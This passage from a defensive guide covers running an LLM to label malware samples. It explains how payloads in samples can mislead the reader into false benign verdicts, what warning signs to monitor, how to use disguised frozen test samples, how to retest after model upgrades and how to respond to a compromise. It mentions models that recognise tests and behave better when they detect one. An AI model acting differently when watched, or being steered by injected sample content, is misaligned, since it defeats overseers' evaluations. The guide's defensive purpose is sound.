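Most samples labelled benign will never be reviewed by a person. Their records should therefore mark the samples as unreviewed, and no other program should treat a benign label as permission to install or run a file.

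Pandey and Bhujang propose a stricter rule for advice. A model should not be able to recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence for it, and its output on severe alerts should only be advisory. Their experiment supports this, since even the strongest defence let some unsafe advice through.

The same caution applies to a malicious verdict, which can safely move a file up the queue but should not block it without confirmation.

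### Warning signs in operation

Monthly totals are unlikely to reveal an attack. If a pipeline processes 10,000 samples a month and 60% are normally benign, chance alone typically moves that share by about half a percentage point from month to month. Thirty-five false benign verdicts would move it by 0.35 points, which is within that normal variation.

The team can track how often the reader labels a file benign after an ordinary detector has flagged it, separately for each source and file type. Several benign verdicts on files that share an unusual passage deserve attention, as do answers that fail the format check. Any attempt by the reader's process to open a network connection or run a program should raise an alarm immediately, because a properly isolated reader needs to do neither.

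The pipeline can also run a few dozen frozen samples every day among the real ones. If the verdicts on them change when nobody has changed the pipeline, the provider may have altered the model or its filters. These samples should look like ordinary traffic, because some models recognise tests, and a model that behaves better when it detects one would make the results look too good. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

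### Testing again after a change

A newer model can be worse at something the pipeline needs. OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted how they handle high-risk requests, but Mowshowitz notes that this only partly fixed the problem. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Neither result concerns labelling, but both are reasons not to assume that earlier test results still hold after an upgrade.

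Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model differs from earlier models in its refusals and in how it handles instructions written for them. A prompt that worked well with the previous version may therefore need rewriting. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A team that tested Mythos would still have to measure refusals on Fable.

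The model sometimes changes within a task. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a benchmark in which Claude Fable 5 flagged about 35% of tasks and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. A separate log event recorded the switch, but the answer did not. A catalogue that stored only the requested model's name would attribute some verdicts to the wrong model, so the pipeline has to read these events and record which model answered.

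The team should run the old and new versions on the same frozen pairs before it switches, and then repeat the adaptive test. Changes to the operator's prompt, the parser or the reasoning setting need the same tests. If the new version breaks a limit set in advance, the team should keep using the old one while it looks for the cause. The team should also add new samples to the frozen set from time to time, keeping them in a separate group so that scores on the original set remain comparable.

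### Responding to a suspected compromise

The team first stops exports and any other process that uses the affected verdicts. Collection can usually continue, because the evidence copies are separate from the reader's output. The team then saves the evidence copy and reading copy of the suspicious sample, along with the prompt, output, model version and logs, before anyone reruns or corrects anything.

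The next step depends on what the attacker reached. If a payload only misled an isolated reader, the team has to correct that sample's record and any actions people or programs took because of it. If the logs show an unexpected connection, a new file or a change to the database, an attacker may have exploited the parser or other software. The team should then treat the case as an ordinary computer intrusion, which means disconnecting the machine, replacing every key it could reach and rebuilding it from a clean copy.

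If one sample has misled the reader, others probably have too. The team can search for samples with the same passage, the same submitter or similar claims, then have a person or a reader that is harder to mislead judge them. In the example above, one corrupted record in a random audit of 200 would suggest about 50 in the month's collection, though the true number could be from a handful to nearly 300.

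The team can resume exports once it has corrected the catalogue and the altered pipeline handles both the original payload and new variants of it. The team then adds the payload to the frozen set to test whether later changes bring the weakness back.
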